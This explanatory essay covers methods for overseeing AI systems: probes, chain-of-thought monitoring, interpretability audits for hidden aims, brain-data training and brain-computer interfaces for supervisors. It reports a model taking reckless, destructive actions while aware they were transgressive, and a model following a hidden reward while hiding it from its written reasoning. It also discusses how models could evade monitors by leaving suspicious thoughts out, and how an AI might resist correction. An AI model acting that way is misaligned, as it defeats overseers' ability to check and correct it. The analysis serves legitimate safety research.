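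In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. This makes it less likely that the actions were innocent mistakes. The risk rating stayed at "very low". The first version of the card mistakenly gave it as "low", which Anthropic (2026) later corrected.

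The rating did rise to "low" in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, but for a different reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, attributes the change to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the rating rose because of how models had behaved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". The release announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), emphasises the model's record scores in an automated audit of its behaviour and mentions tests by outside organisations. One of these organisations, METR (2026), studied the model's ability to do AI research but did not assess its alignment.

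Internal findings may influence decisions in ways that a system card doesn't record, such as persuading engineers to retrain a model before anyone considers releasing it. But to show that these findings matter, a company could state in advance which result would delay a release. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether a company that released a model despite a worrying result weighed that result carefully or set it aside.

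### Probes in deployed systems

Full audits are slow, while a probe can check every conversation as it happens. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are "really simple, really boring", but that he was won over because they work. A linear probe that reads 5,000 activations needs about 5,000 multiplications, whereas a large model performs billions of operations per token. Google has used probes to detect misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. Its researchers found that probes trained on short prompts often did badly on long ones, which matters in real use.

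Even an accurate probe needs a second check. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a probe detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A slower and more expensive model could examine the roughly 1% of conversations that were flagged, which would cost far less than running it on all of them.

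Probes are well suited to detecting misuse because developers can collect many labelled examples of it. Their examples of deception by models are mostly artificial, taken from models trained or instructed to deceive. A probe may learn what those examples have in common and miss deception that arises in other ways, and no one can measure how often this happens without real cases to test on.

### Reading the chain of thought

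Chain-of-thought monitoring takes even less human effort. A second language model reads the first one's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. It reads thousands of tokens in seconds, whereas an attribution graph takes hours and explains only one token. The explanation is also already in words.

The method works only if the reasoning is legible, meaning a reader can follow it, and faithful, meaning it includes what actually determined the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave unfaithful reasoning when it worked backwards from a user's hint and presented the result as a calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found another example when they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear when the researchers put the model's activations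 into words. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and used it to steer the model, it gave odd numbers more often.

Monitoring is probably more reliable on difficult tasks. A model that can't finish a long calculation in a single pass through its layers has to write down intermediate results, and it may need to do the same for a complicated plan to cheat. Nanda makes this argument but accepts that it can fail in many ways. The argument doesn't apply to simple misbehaviour that needs no working, such as the misleading variable about macros.

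Training can also make a model's written reasoning less legible and faithful. If developers penalise a model for writing suspicious thoughts, it can avoid the penalty by giving up the behaviour or by leaving the thoughts out, and the second may be easier to learn. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 mentions a practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Reasoning may become harder to read even without such pressure. The reasoning text of Mythos 5 was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models, and OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Future models might also reason partly in lists of numbers rather than text.

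*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the models Anthropic uses as evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test. If the evaluators share its blind spots, their agreement that its reasoning looks harmless is weaker evidence than it seems. A monitor from another developer would reduce this problem, but would not help with reasoning the model doesn't write out.

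### Nanda's argument about deception

The case for internal methods is that a deceptive model can control what it writes more easily than what happens inside it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" that looking inside models might let developers systematically block jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) instead of discovering them one at a time. Others saw interpretability as the only reliable way to detect deception.

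Nanda once held that view but rejected it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agrees that tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but objects that people hold those tests to a strict standard and then assume that internal methods would meet it. Superposition and the errors in tools such as sparse autoencoders limit what anyone can conclude from activations, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and expects neither kind of method to reach that for systems far more intelligent than people without a major breakthrough. He is less confident about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

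A reader commenting on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could rebuild it from the parts they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. The proposal is sound in principle, but nobody is close to carrying it out. Another reader replied that existing explanations covered only tiny parts of models, and accounted for perhaps 20 to 50% of even those. Nanda added that a reconstruction could carry over more than its labels suggest, for instance through the exact values of the activations.

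A more modest defence of internal methods is that they need only add evidence to other tests. Nanda takes this position and recommends combining several imperfect checks, including interpretability, although he thinks chain-of-thought monitoring is easier to achieve. How much a check adds depends on whether it fails on the same models as the others. Suppose that behavioural tests miss half of all deceptive models and an internal test misses 70%. Together they miss 35% if their failures are independent, but 50% if the internal test catches only models that the behavioural tests also catch.

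Internal methods may help more with interpreting test results than with finding hidden behaviours. In the benchmark of Sheshadri and colleagues, methods that did not examine the model's internals also found the opposition to AI regulation that internal tools revealed, and no internal tool helped the agent discover the models that praised only Anthropic researchers. In seven evaluations, however, verbalised activations revealed test-awareness that was absent from the model's text.

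### When an audit finds nothing

If an audit finds a suspicious mechanism, researchers can test it by changing the activations, varying the prompt or searching the training data, as they did with the answers in Russian. If it finds nothing, the model may have no bad aim, or the tools may have missed one. This result is more reassuring if the tools rarely miss bad aims.

Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden bad aim, and s the probability that the audit finds such an aim if it exists. Assuming that the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after it finds nothing is

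p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

Suppose the probability p that a model has a hidden aim is 10% before the audit. The best tool in the benchmark succeeded in 58% of runs, and if s is 58%, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 4.5%. The average success rate was 22.2% for the hardest group, models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. At that rate, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 8%. An audit would have to find about 99% of hidden aims to lower it to 0.1%.

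For real models, s is unknown and could be lower than in any of these experiments. Researchers gave the benchmark models their behaviours through brief, narrow training, which tends to leave clear traces in the activations. An aim that developed gradually over long training might be more diffuse. A model that recognised the audit as a test could also behave well throughout.

Developers could estimate s better by planting different aims in copies of the model they plan to release and having a separate team audit those copies alongside the original. The auditors would not know which copies had been altered or how. A report of finding nothing in the original would be much more informative if it also included how many planted aims the auditors had missed.

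## Brain recordings used to train and steer AI models

Some researchers hope to make bad aims rarer in AI models by training them on recordings of human brain activity as well as on what people write and choose. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes two possible benefits. Someone answering questions at a keyboard for half an hour produces a few pages of text, and recording their brain activity at the same time would add far more data. The data might also be better, because a model trained on it could learn to think about a sentence roughly as people do, instead of only to produce the same sentence.

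### What a recording might add to a choice

Developers already train language models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and training favours answers like the ones they chose. A choice shows what someone decided but not how they decided it. Suppose two people reject a plan to lie to a customer, one because lying is wrong and the other because the customer would find out. They give the same label, so a model trained on their labels could learn either reason. If it learned the second, it might lie when it expected nobody to find out.

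Mineault and colleagues propose brain data as a form of process supervision, which trains a model to follow the right steps as well as reach the right answer. They point out that a model can imitate people's behaviour through shortcuts and then fail badly in unfamiliar situations. They expect brain data to help most with judgements that people can't easily put into words, such as moral intuitions, impressions of other people and a driver's split-second reactions. It could also help when researchers want to learn about a hidden mental state itself, such as whether a speaker means to deceive.

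A reader of the LessWrong essay imagines a remark that scores 4 out of 10 for approval, 6 for cringe and 7 for humour. Hardly anyone could report fifteen such ratings at once, although the reactions are all in the brain. The reader adds that some of the relevant brain areas are deep and hard to record from, and that skin conductance or facial expressions might work better.

### How brain-tuning works

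Brain-tuning is further training of an AI model so that its activations predict recorded brain responses. In a typical experiment, people listen to stories in an fMRI scanner, and the model later processes the same audio. Let sₜ be the audio leading up to time t, f(sₜ) the model's activations and yₜ the recorded response. Training minimises

L = Σₜ ‖yₜ − W f(sₜ)‖²

W is a linear map that turns a few hundred activations into predictions for thousands of voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that fMRI measures. Training adjusts both W and the model's weights. Adjusting only W would measure how much the model already resembles the brain, but would not increase the resemblance.

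To score a tuned model, researchers freeze its weights, fit a new linear map and calculate the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to a held-out story. They call this score brain alignment. The name is unfortunate because "alignment" in AI safety usually means that a system's aims agree with what people want, and a high score doesn't show that.

Representational similarity analysis compares a brain and a model without fitting a map between them. The researcher measures how different the brain's responses are for every pair of stimuli, does the same for the model's activations, and correlates the two lists of differences. Suppose the brain's responses differ by 2 for dog and wolf, 9 for dog and car, and 8 for wolf and car, while the model's activations differ by 0.3, 1.1 and 1.0. The two lists are almost perfectly correlated because, in both systems, dog and wolf produce similar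 responses and car produces a different one. This method usually compares the model's activations as a whole, whereas a linear map can succeed by using a small part of them.

### Speech models tuned on fMRI

Mineault and colleagues describe early experiments in which brain-tuning made three families of speech model rely less on the raw sound of speech and do better on tasks that involve meaning. Each model learned from one person's recordings, so it might have picked up peculiarities of that person's brain. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) therefore tuned two 90-million-weight models, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, on recordings from three people at once. Each person had listened to about 16 hours of stories from a radio programme.

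The researchers tested the models on five other people, who had each listened for about 6.4 hours. With about a fifth of the data, a tuned model predicted these people's brain responses as well as the original model did at its best. With all the data, brain alignment was up to 50% higher than before tuning. It also rose for 16 people in a separate dataset, who had listened to a different story lasting 56 minutes. The tuned models had evidently learned something that different brains share. They did slightly worse in the auditory cortex, possibly because the larger language areas dominated the training.

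fMRI tracks blood oxygen, so a model tuned on it might have learned more about blood flow than about neurons. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) tested this in *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, using recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. They tuned three copies of the speech model WavLM, each on 18 to 20 hours of fMRI from one person. They then used these models to predict electrical activity at 1,268 electrodes in nine surgical patients who had listened to a 30-minute podcast.

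The tuned models made slightly better predictions. The power of the prediction error fell by 1.16% for fluctuations slower than one cycle every four seconds, and by 0.602% for faster ones. The fMRI images were taken too infrequently to record the faster fluctuations, so the models could not have copied them from the scans. Tuning probably strengthened the models' response to features of speech that matter to the brain, many of which change quickly. Tuning on scans with half as many images worked almost as well.

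The gain grew with the logarithm of the number of stories. Going from 50 stories to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, so further improvement soon requires much more data.

### Whether brain-like models are better at language

Moussa and Toneva also tested how well their speech models identify the sounds in speech and the type of sentence. The brain-tuned models never did worse than the originals, and they improved with more brain data. But the researchers got the same improvement by tuning the speech model on the activations of Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion weights, so a developer could use another AI model instead of a scanner for these tasks.

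Conversely, Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, asked whether a model gets worse when it becomes less like a brain. They trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion weights to keep predicting text well while making their activations useless for predicting fMRI. During training, a linear map learned to predict the brain responses from each model's activations, and gradient reversal flipped the sign of the updates that reached the model. This trained the model to remove the information about the brain that the map was learning to find.

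The recordings came from eight people who spent about 40 minutes reading a chapter of Harry Potter and six who read 11 stories. For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained other copies in the same way but with the brain images in the wrong order, so there was no real connection to remove. They then compared the models on more than 200 language tasks.

The less brain-like models did worse overall, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance for GPT-2 with the Harry Potter recordings and varied with the other dataset, where the removal had worked less well. Averaged over models and datasets, performance did not drop significantly in any single area of language, such as syntax or semantics. The researchers also made brain-tuned versions, which beat the comparison models in every setting. However, the original models still beat the brain-tuned ones in some settings. A developer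 would care most about this last comparison, because the original models need no extra training.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that models need brain alignment to be competent at language, but there is a simpler explanation. Activity in the brain's language areas depends on the meaning and grammar of what a person reads, so a model that loses all the information that predicts that activity probably loses information about meaning and grammar too. It would then do worse on language tasks whether or not brains use the same information.

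Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, help clarify what the score measures. They used integrated gradients to find which earlier words in a story helped five language models predict brain responses, and which helped them predict the next word. The two sets of words were largely different. Predicting the next word depended more on nearby grammar, while predicting brain responses depended more on meaning and on story elements such as characters, speech and emotions. A high score may therefore show that a model keeps track of who is doing what, which honest and dishonest readers both do.

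### A test on moral judgements

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing brain-tuning on values. The team used fMRI scans from an earlier experiment in which people read short descriptions of moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated how moral each was from 1 to 4. In 450 training runs, they tuned four language models on these scans, on a set of moral questions called ETHICS, or on both. The scores below are correlations between predicted and recorded brain activity on data held back from training.

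| Model | No tuning | Tuned on ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

Each score has a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so none of these changes means much. The models predicted no better in the regions of interest than in visual areas, which the researchers included as a control because they expected no improvement there. Adding fMRI did not reliably help with the moral questions either. RoBERTa averaged 80.6% with the scans and 79.0% without, while DeBERTa averaged 52.9% with them and 64.1% without. DeBERTa's results varied greatly from run to run, and only three of its runs used ETHICS alone.

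Tuning didn't make the models more brain-like, so the experiment can't show whether a more brain-like model would make better moral judgements. Mineault and colleagues, discussing a null result on fMRI from moral decisions, suggest that there may have been too little data. That is plausible, given that the speech models were still improving with 16 hours of stories per person. The models in the moral experiment were also small, with at most 864 million weights, and were built to classify text, so a modern chat model might respond differently.

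*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tuned language models on 3,960 human decisions in moral dilemmas, without brain data. The models became substantially better at predicting what people would decide and began to express indecision, which none of them had done before. They still could not predict people's responses in a large share of the scenarios. Brain data would have to improve on this result to be worth collecting, perhaps in those scenarios.

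### Attention and preferences from EEG

EEG is much cheaper than fMRI, and researchers have tried using it to adjust a model while it runs. If aᵢ is the share of a transformer's attention that goes to token i, a program can multiply it by a factor gᵢ and rescale the results so that they still add up to 1:

a′ᵢ = aᵢgᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ

If two words have attention shares of 0.5 each and the factors are 1.5 and 1, the new shares are 0.6 and 0.4. In *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, Short, Basart and Erisken (2026) steered the attention of a Llama model with 3 billion weights in this way. They took the weighting from the EEG of people reading the same text, giving less weight to alpha rhythms and more to theta and gamma rhythms. They applied it only in the early layers and did not train the model further. In *Human brain activity for machine attention*, Muttenthaler, Hollenstein and Barrett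 (2020) had instead used EEG to guide a model's attention during training.

Short and colleagues report gains of 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points on reading comprehension. Control runs with shuffled or misaligned EEG recordings did not reproduce the improvement, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the model's attention would have helped. However, the EEG may have helped only because brain responses vary with the length and rarity of a word. A program could work out both from the text, so the fairest comparison would be with a weighting based on those two properties.

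The gains were clearest with EEG averaged over many readers, which suggests that the useful part of the signal is shared across readers. The method might help a model read slightly better, but it gives the model no information about any particular person's values.

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, tried to extract preferences from EEG recordings of 12 people who each read about 400 sentences from film reviews. A decoder based on a Llama model with 8 billion weights had to pick the more positive of two sentences. It was right 79.3% of the time from the text alone, 82.9% when it also had the EEG, and 75.4% when random noise replaced the EEG. Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2 to write more positive reviews, which worked about as well as training on explicit human ratings.

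The decoder got most of its accuracy from the text, and the brain recordings added 3.6 percentage points. Participants judged whether each sentence was positive or negative, and the researchers counted the positive one as preferred, so the labels didn't reflect which sentences each participant liked.

### Brain responses to errors as a reward

When people watch a robot make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) emphasises that this response is automatic, so an observer can give feedback without stopping to press a button. Most earlier systems treated it as a yes-or-no alarm. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used its estimated probability instead:

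reward = 1 − p

Here p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person has just seen an error. If p is 0.8, the robot gets a reward of 0.2 for that step, in addition to any reward for completing the task or penalty for hitting something.

Kim trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can among obstacles and put it down at a target. The arm did better with the EEG rewards than with a reward for the task alone, and often nearly as well as with a detailed reward that an engineer had designed. It did so even though the decoder detected errors only slightly better than chance for some people.

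A weak decoder can be enough because training averages over many steps. Suppose a decoder is right 60% of the time and gives a reward of 1 when it detects no error and 0 when it detects one. Good moves then earn 0.6 on average and bad moves 0.4. After 100 moves of each kind, this difference of 0.2 has a typical random error of about 0.07, so the robot can distinguish good moves from bad fairly clearly. But averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If a safe but unfamiliar movement always surprises the observer, the robot will learn to avoid it.

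The 12 people in Kim's data had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, not the simulated arm, and Kim replayed their EEG during training. A program presumably determined when the simulated arm had made a mistake and then supplied a suitable recording. If so, the experiment shows that a robot can learn from signals as noisy as real EEG, but not that an observer's brain would supply the right judgement about a new task.

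*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also used decoders trained on earlier recordings, to help train a seven-jointed robot arm to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster with the brain signals, and its final success rate was sometimes higher, depending on how much weight the signals had in the reward. Too little weight could presumably make the signals ineffective and too much could outweigh the reward for the task itself, and an engineer may not know the best value in advance.

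Researchers have also tried infrared measurements of blood oxygen. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) proposed that blood flow in a person's prefrontal cortex varies with how well an AI agent is doing as the person follows its progress. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) then trained programs to distinguish levels of agent performance from these signals alone. Participants reported less mental effort when they were passive than when they demonstrated the task. This work lays the groundwork for training agents but does not show that an agent can learn a task from the signal.

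All of these methods need an observer who can tell good performance from bad. A person can see a robot arm hit a bottle, but someone who misses a flaw in a long computer program will produce no error response to it. Brain signals could make supervision less tiring, but they do not reveal mistakes that the observer fails to notice.

### From resemblance to values

People lie, hold grudges and make mistakes, so a model that reproduced a person's thinking perfectly could do the same. This is why Mineault and colleagues would copy only selected properties of the brain. But to build a dataset of honest or fair judgements, researchers must first decide which judgements were honest or fair, mostly based on what people said and did.

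Decoding has a similar problem, which the LessWrong essay calls grounding. To learn what approval looks like in a recording, a decoder needs examples of moments when people approved of something. If researchers identify those moments by asking people, the decoder will also learn from polite lies and from honest mistakes people make about their own feelings. The essay suggests that a 1-to-10 rating scale might work as well as a brain recording.

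Knowing more about the brain could even make some AI systems harder to correct. A reader of the essay mentions cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which an AI system is uncertain about what a person wants and tries to find out. Such a system has a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person may have information it lacks. That reason disappears once the system can predict the person accurately. If its model of the person's values is slightly wrong, it may then resist correction.

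The best evidence that human-likeness brings wider benefits comes from vision. Mineault and colleagues describe image models that coped better with unfamiliar kinds of image after researchers tuned them on people's judgements of which pictures are similar. In another experiment, researchers trained networks to concentrate on the parts of a picture that people had clicked on as important, and the networks became harder to fool with tiny malicious changes. Karpov and colleagues mention a study that found a similar benefit from recordings of monkeys' brains. Only this last study used brain data. These gains improve safety, since a system that misreads a scene can do harm even if its goals are good. But they are gains in perception, and nobody has yet shown a similar gain in honesty or moral judgement.

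### When brain data would be worth collecting

Mineault and colleagues describe two ways brain data could be better than behavioural data. It could contain information that behaviour can't reveal, or it could provide more bits per dollar, which depends on how much information a recording carries and how much each additional hour costs. They advise researchers to establish such an advantage before collecting recordings on a large scale.

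The second condition is hard to meet at present. Mineault and colleagues estimate that many kinds of human behaviour convey up to about 10 bits per second, and that the best fMRI decoding yields about 7. At hypothetical prices of $20 an hour for an annotator and $600 an hour for a scanner, the annotator could provide up to 1,800 bits per dollar and the scanner about 42. Cheaper devices such as EEG caps would narrow the gap only if their signals were informative enough.

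The first condition is more promising, but most experiments so far have used tasks that don't meet it. The people in the moral experiment gave ratings, and the film reviews already had labels. An observer could report a robot's mistake with a button, so the main advantage of the error signal is convenience. A better test would involve judgements that people hold back. Researchers could pay participants to approve some AI answers that they believe are wrong, and record their brains as they do so. If one model learned from the recordings and another from the approvals, the first should be better at rejecting wrong answers to questions that neither had seen. The researchers could learn the participants' real opinions by asking afterwards, when the participants would have nothing to gain from lying. They should also train a third model on those later answers, since brain data would have little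 practical value if asking again in private worked as well.

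## Brain-computer interfaces as a means of supervising AI

Recordings of brain activity might also be useful after training, while an AI system is running. A supervisor has to decide what to allow and what to stop, then send those decisions to a computer. Some researchers and companies think a brain-computer interface could let supervisors send decisions faster than they can by hand or speech. This would help only if such interfaces are fast and reliable enough, and if sending decisions is what takes up the supervisor's time.

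### What speech implants can do

The longest record of a high-performance speech implant comes from one man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He is paralysed, and his natural speech is very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons placed four Utah arrays, with 256 electrodes in all, in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which of the 39 sounds of American English he is attempting. Language models then choose the most likely words from a 125,000-word vocabulary, and a computer can read the sentence aloud in an imitation of his former voice.

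In 19 months he used the system for more than 3,800 hours, mostly without researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with about 6 using his previous head-operated mouse. He also kept his full-time job.

In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, over 99% of the words were correct when he tried to speak aloud, at 31 words per minute. Mouthing the words was less tiring and raised the speed to 50 words per minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. Conversation was harder, and he rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct, fixed another 13% himself and called 26% mostly correct, which leaves about 8% that were wrong.

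This is still a large improvement. According to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use* (2024), the first speech decoder for a paralysed person appeared in 2021 with a 50-word vocabulary. Two devices from 2023 had much larger vocabularies but got about one word in four wrong.

Other implants decode attempted finger movements. Tech Explorist's *New brain implant lets paralyzed patients type with thoughts* describes a system that assigns each letter on a keyboard to a finger position. One of its two participants typed 22 words per minute, with errors in 1.6% of words.

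In the study by Card and colleagues, cables through the man's skin connect him to four computers on a cart, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the system. Companies are trying to remove the cables. According to News India Times' *She lost her voice*, the first participant in a trial by Paradromics has an implant with over 400 electrodes, and a wire under her skin links it to a wireless transmitter in her chest. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn't Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* reports that the company plans to enrol ten people.

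Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and at least 26 by May, according to digifella's *Neuralink May 2026 Update* (2026), a summary of one of the company's videos. Most published coverage has focused on people who use the implant to move a cursor, but Neuralink has also begun a speech trial called VOICE. Particle News' *Neuralink shows brain implant turning thought into spoken words for ALS patient* reports that the prototype makes errors and has a delay of a few seconds.

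### Decoding inner speech

The man with ALS has to try to speak, even if he makes no sound. An interface that decoded imagined words would take less effort and might be faster, but it could pick up words the person meant to keep private.

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, including the same man. They compared brain activity when participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard or silently read seven short words. Each word produced a similar pattern of activity in all these conditions, but the pattern was weaker when the person was not trying to speak. In one participant, a decoder identified which of the seven words she was hearing with 92% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing.

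Three of the participants then tried an interface that decoded sentences as they imagined them. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. Two of them tried it with 125,000 words, and the error rate was between 26% and 54%. This is much less accurate than decoding attempted speech.

In these experiments, the participants imagined words because the researchers had asked them to. To find out whether the electrodes also pick up unprompted inner speech, Kunz and colleagues asked one participant to memorise three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. People tend to remember such a sequence by repeating something like "up, right, up" to themselves. The researchers could decode the directions from her speech area while she was waiting to move, but not when she had only one arrow to remember or when the same movements appeared as a drawing, which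 people can remember as a picture.

In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. But when the researchers asked people to think about a favourite film quotation or a favourite food, the output was mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues say that nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. Some thoughts may not consist of words, and better electrodes in the speech area would not help decode those.

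### Bits per second

Words per minute can't be compared directly with clicks, so engineers use the information transfer rate, which is the number of bits per second a person can send through an interface, allowing for errors. If a person chooses among N equally likely options and the decoder is right with probability P, each choice carries

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

bits, assuming that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. Multiplying B by the number of choices per second gives the rate.

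A perfectly decoded choice between two options carries 1 bit. At 90% accuracy, the formula gives 1 − 0.14 − 0.33 = 0.53 bits, so errors in a tenth of the choices remove almost half of the information. A supervisor could make each choice three times and take the majority, which would raise accuracy to 97% but reduce the information per attempt from 0.53 bits to about 0.27, or about 0.82 bits for all three attempts.

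EEG does badly by this measure. In the study by Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues, the successful decoders distinguished left from right fist movements with somewhat more than 70% accuracy. A two-way choice at 70% accuracy carries 0.12 bits, so if each choice takes four seconds, the rate is 0.03 bits per second. Mineault and colleagues estimate 7 bits per second for the best fMRI decoding, but the user has to lie in a scanner.

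In 2024, Mineault and colleagues estimated information rates of 9 to 13 bits per second for speech implants, 39 for natural speech and about 10 for human behaviour in general. The methods behind such estimates differ, so only large gaps between them are informative. For the man who mouths 50 words per minute at 96.5% accuracy, the formula gives 16.1 bits per word, or about 13 bits per second, which is the top of the 2024 range for implants. An older decoder working at 60 words per minute with a quarter of the words wrong would score nearly as high, at 12. This measure barely reflects the main gains since 2023, which have been in accuracy and in months of dependable use.

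The figure of 13 is also a high estimate of the information the brain signals carry, because some words are much more likely than others in real sentences, and the decoder's language models supply some of what the electrodes miss.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| EEG, imagined left or right hand (70% accurate, one choice in four seconds) | 0.03 |
| Eye tracking, large squares on a screen | 2.6 |
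| Implant in the speech area, cursor on small squares | 2.9 |
| Best fMRI decoding (2024 estimate) | 7 |
| Neuralink's fastest reported cursor user | Over 10 |
| Speech implant, mouthed words | About 13 |
| Natural speech (2024 estimate) | 39 |

The eye-tracking figure and the 2.9 come from the man with ALS, who can use both methods. With a grid of 196 small squares, his implant was much faster than eye tracking, which reached only 0.8 bits per second. With 36 large squares, eye tracking was faster, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 for the implant. A supervisor who mostly answers yes or no needs only two large buttons, so might be able to use an eye tracker instead of having surgery.

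Neuralink's figure comes from digifella, whose summary suggests that implant users may soon regularly outperform people who use an ordinary mouse. That would be a remarkable achievement for people who can't move their hands, but the best implant now offers a supervisor who can move theirs roughly what a mouse already does.

### Supervision, enhancement and merging

The most direct proposal is to use these interfaces for oversight. In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Burns describes a project to study whether they could, within five years, support real-time human oversight and faster intervention in a future with general or superintelligent AI, and whether this would make economic sense. Burns aims to produce a research roadmap, so the project gives a reason to investigate the idea but is not yet evidence that it works. The idea is also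 outside the mainstream of work on neuroscience and AI safety. The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues lists eight ways neuroscience could help, and an interface for supervisors is not one of them.

A brain-computer interface could convey more than a supervisor's yes or no. Decoders might eventually detect how confident the supervisor is, or the brain's automatic response to a mistake. The interface could also free the hands of someone operating a machine alongside a robot.

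Others hope that interfaces will make people more capable, including AI safety researchers. Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding in January 2026, has the most ambitious plans of this kind. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, co-founder Alex Blania argues that if very capable AI is coming, people need a way to use it to become more creative and to understand more. He considers such a device "equally important as AGI [artificial general intelligence] itself". Another co-founder, Sumner Norman, says that restoring lost functions and adding new ones "live on a continuum", so he expects the technology that helps patients today to later give new abilities to anyone who wants them.

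Norman may be right about the hardware, but enhancing a researcher would require an interface to do something very different from the speech and cursor implants described above, which record what a person already intends to say or do. Researchers who can talk and type are more often held up by not knowing what to write than by getting words out. To help with that, an interface would have to improve memory or reasoning, probably by sending signals into the brain, and none of these trials attempts this. An enhancement would also be available to people who make AI more powerful. Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, and general enhancement of researchers would have difficulty meeting that condition.

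Supporters of merging go further and want people and AI to become, in some sense, one system. Musk has argued for years that people exchange information with computers too slowly, and that a much faster link would let them keep up with AI. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argues that two species will clash if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He thinks a merge could involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot.

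Altman's argument depends on how merging would affect the goals of the person and the AI system. A fast link to a system with harmful goals wouldn't change those goals, and it would give the system better access to a human being. If the system already shares the person's goals, the conflict Altman fears is absent even without a link. Merging would solve the problem by itself only if the link brought their goals together, and nobody has described how it could do that without simply changing the person's goals to suit the machine.

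A merged system that has to wait for its human part to think would also be slower than an AI system with no human part, so competition would push people to leave more and more to the machine. Supporters could reply that people who understand AI from being merged with it would at least make better decisions about it and share more of its benefits. Those are good reasons to want the technology, but they don't show that it would let people control AI.

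### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents ran at once on one of its internal platforms. If people had to give each agent one yes-or-no verdict per minute, they would need to send 30,000 bits per minute, or 500 bits per second. Fifty people could do this if each could send 10 bits per second without pausing.

Fifty people are too few even to send the verdicts. A person who scores 10 bits per second with a cursor picks one target out of hundreds about once a second, and each pick carries many bits because there are so many targets. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so at one answer per second the job needs 500 people.

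Those 500 people would also have to approve actions without reviewing them. If a supervisor reads a 200-word summary of what an agent has just done, at 250 words per minute, and then takes one second to press a key, each verdict takes 49 seconds, and keeping up with all the agents requires 24,500 people. A perfect implant that eliminated the key press would still leave 24,000. Halving the length of the summaries would reduce the number from 24,500 to 12,500, and software that picked out the 1% of agents most in need of attention would reduce it from 24,500 to 245.

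| Change | Supervisors needed |
|---|---|
| None | 24,500 |
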